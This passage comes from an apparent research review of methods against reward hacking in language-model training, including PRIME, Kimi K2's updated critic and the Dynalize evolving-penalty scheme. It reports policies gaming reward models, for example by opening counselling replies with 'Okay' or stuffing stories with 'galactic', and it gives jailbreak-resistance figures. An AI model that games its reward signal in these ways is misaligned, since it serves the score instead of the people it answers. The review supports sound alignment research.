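In a second experiment, the researchers trained a reward model in advance on 500,000 extra answers from other language models, then either froze it or kept updating it. The frozen version was good at distinguishing the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones at first, but got steadily worse. The updated version became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better. This is more convincing than R2M's accuracy test because it uses the policy's latest answers and checks them with an independent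 rule.

The best reward model had no advance training. It started as a copy of the initial policy, so every token's reward was zero until the first update. Cui and colleagues suggest that it worked better because it learned only from the policy's own answers.

In PRIME, the policy by default uses token rewards computed just before the reward model's latest update. Recomputing them after the update made the reward model more accurate, but the policy's results were about the same. A delay of one update therefore seems harmless, though this comparison doesn't show the effect of longer delays.

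The main error that answer checking misses is a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. If two sign errors cancel out, the rule accepts the solution, and the reward model learns to favour both errors. Adding up token rewards can make this worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the sum accumulates the reward model's mistakes, so the policy can exploit steps with falsely high scores. It describes an alternative, PURE, which values a solution by its worst step.

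PRIME learned from the share of tests passed as well as from right-or-wrong outcomes, so *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) is slightly too strict in objecting that it works only with the latter. The same paper trains its step-level model on pairs of attempts at a task, using the Bradley-Terry formula. In principle, people could choose the better attempt in each pair, which would extend the method to writing or advice, but the developer would again have to pay for labels.

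### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI tried to use evidence from checkable tasks to help with uncheckable ones. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company trained K2, a trillion-parameter model. For tasks such as creative writing, K2 also acts as a critic that compares its own answers in pairs, using three sets of written criteria: general values, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and instructions that human annotators wrote for particular situations. Before reinforcement learning, the developers trained K2 for this role on public and internal preference data.

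During the run, the developers "continuously update the critic" using the policy's answers to prompts that have verifiable rewards. They do this to base the critic's more subjective judgements on objective results, and to have its standards change along with the policy.

This is a rare industrial example of continuous training, as defined here. But the description leaves out how many policy updates pass between critic updates, what loss the critic trains on, and whether it has its own copy of the parameters. If the critic and the policy share parameters, every policy update also changes the critic. Moving the parameters shouldn't be an obstacle to frequent updates, since Moonshot's system takes under 30 seconds to send a complete new version of K2 to the machines that generate answers.

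The evidence that updating the critic helps is indirect. K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark with an AI judge, and the best of the six other models won 72.8%. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 blind votes from users. But K2 also differed from its competitors in size, pretraining data and many other parts of its training. The evaluation doesn't include a version with a frozen critic, so it doesn't measure how much the updates contributed.

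The critic was also meant to improve safety, but the results were mixed. On prompts seeking harmful content, K2 resisted 92% of attacks that repeatedly revised the request, while three other open models resisted 75% or fewer. K2 resisted 65% of attacks that escalated gradually over a conversation, compared with 86% for Qwen3.

### Does judging mathematics teach a model to judge writing?

Moonshot's approach depends on what the critic learns from checkable tasks helping it judge uncheckable ones. This is plausible for the parts of an open-ended answer that can be right or wrong, such as the dates in travel advice or whether a summary contradicts its source. A critic that has become better at following an argument may notice such errors. K2's checkable tasks also included instructions about length and style that a program could test, so the critic may have learned from more than mathematics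 and code.

Tone is harder to teach with checkable tasks, because mathematics problems don't train a critic to judge whether a condolence message is too cheerful or an apology sounds sincere. Those problems usually have a single correct answer, so the critic might even learn to favour decisive answers in general, although someone asking for personal advice may be better served by a question. Safety is partly checkable. A critic can check whether instructions for making a weapon would work, but it must also rate working instructions as worse than ones that fail.

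Hong and colleagues tested five ordinary preference reward models on the mathematics solutions and found accuracies between 47% and 53%, about the same as guessing. This shows that a model can learn preferences without learning to check mathematics. However, the comparison put the preference models at a disadvantage, because they didn't see the reference answers and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural cutoff between right and wrong.

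Even within mathematics, skill at judging solutions may not transfer to writing them. The reward models in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* were language models that could also write solutions, but the only one that improved at writing solutions was the worst at selecting them.

Neither result tests transfer in the direction Moonshot needs, from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. A direct test would start with two copies of the same critic, freeze one, and update the other on mathematics and code. People would compare 3,000 pairs of answers, 1,000 each for fiction, personal advice and safety, and the developer would count how often each critic agreed with them. At $0.67 per comparison, the labels would cost about $2,000. If the updated critic did better only on factual questions, the developer would still need fresh human preferences for the rest.

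### Writing new penalties during the run

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, don't rely on transfer. Their method, Dynalize, looks for exploits directly in the policy's open-ended answers. The reward model stays fixed, and the training reward is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

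where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $\mathcal B_t$ is the list of penalties in force at step $t$. An AI judge sets $h_j$ to 1 if the answer shows bad habit $j$ and to 0 otherwise. Each habit costs $\lambda = 0.5$ points.

Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the answers that the reward model favours, because training already discourages the others. If it finds the same flaw on at least two prompts, it can propose a penalty, and a second check discards any proposal that repeats an existing penalty. Each round adds at most one penalty to the list, and the system removes a penalty when none of the sampled answers trigger it any more. This happens in the background while training continues, and changes to the list take effect with the next batch.

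The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on two tasks. One was replying to people in counselling conversations, with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The other was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. AI judges scored the results on separate benchmarks.

| Reward and checkpoint | Counselling, scored 1 to 6 | Stories, scored 0 to 100 |
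|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward model alone, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize, best checkpoint | 3.92 | 62.1 |
| Dynalize, average over steps 150–200 | 3.84 | 60.8 |

The policies trained on the reward model alone got higher reward scores late in training, at 1.00 against 0.92 for counselling and 12.19 against 10.93 for stories, but wrote worse answers. By the end, their exploits included beginning about 60% of counselling replies with "Okay" and using the word "galactic" in almost every story. With Dynalize, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" also rose until a penalty covered that opening.

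A penalty works only while some answers avoid the habit, because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward of each group of sixteen answers. If a share $p$ of the group has the habit, a penalty of $\lambda$ changes those answers' advantages by $-\lambda(1-p)$ and the others' by $+\lambda p$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $p = 0.6$, these changes are −0.2 and +0.3. At $p = 1$ both are zero, because every answer loses the same 0.5 points. GLM 5.2 therefore has to detect a habit before every answer has it. The penalty must also exceed the extra reward the habit earns, since a habit that earns 0.8 extra points from the reward model still gains 0.3 after losing 0.5.

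The benchmark gains are somewhat less convincing because GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in the counselling benchmark and judged the results. Two other AI judges rated the same counselling conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 late in training, compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45, so bias in the judging is unlikely to explain the counselling result. The researchers report no similar check for stories.

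One of the benchmark's five criteria also penalises repeated phrases and formulaic replies, and the researchers instructed GLM 5.2 to look for similar flaws. That criterion improved by 1.14 points, and the other four by 0.29 on average. On those four, the ordinary run's best checkpoint was only about 0.1 points behind Dynalize's late average. Most of the benefit is that the policy sounds less mechanical and the developer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment.

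Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 pairs, each with one answer that triggered no penalties and scored highly under the old reward model, and another that triggered at least one penalty. They retrained the reward model on these and the original 30,000 pairs, then started a new run. The retrained model's accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the new policy exploited it too, mostly through different habits.

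The researchers conclude that a developer has to look for exploits during training. Their result shows that fixing a list of known exploits isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against updating a reward model, because the researchers retrained theirs only once, using AI-written penalties instead of new human preferences, and then froze it again. Continuous training could have responded to the new habits as they appeared.

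Dynalize avoids training a second network, but it still takes compute to run. Over 200 steps, GLM 5.2 reads about 40 samples of answers, while the judge has to check all 102,400 rollouts.

### Which errors get through

The four methods differ most in what their new evidence can reveal.

| Method | New evidence | What changes besides the policy | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Solutions that a rule accepts, and spoiled copies of them | The reward model | Exploits that look nothing like the spoiled copies |
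| PRIME | Whether the final answer is right | The step-level reward model | Bad reasoning that reaches a right answer |
| Kimi K2 | The policy's answers to checkable prompts | The critic | Poor taste or tone that no check covers |
| Dynalize | A language model's reading of recent answers | The list of penalties | Flaws that the language model misses or likes |

Cooper and PRIME have the most reliable evidence to update from, but only for tasks with known answers. Dynalize works on open-ended tasks, but it depends on an AI, GLM 5.2, to judge what counts as good writing or counselling. If GLM 5.2 rates flattery as highly as the reward model does, it won't propose a penalty for it. The penalties can also discourage useful behaviour. One of the counselling penalties applies when a reply reassures the patient, unprompted, that an exercise won't be a burden, which some psychologists might consider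 good practice.

Human review would take little time here. The counselling run produced 20 penalties in 200 steps, each a sentence or two long. Because the list updates in the background, a psychologist could approve or reject each penalty without stopping the run. Reviewers would judge 20 general rules instead of thousands of pairs of answers, but they would see only the flaws that the language model had noticed.
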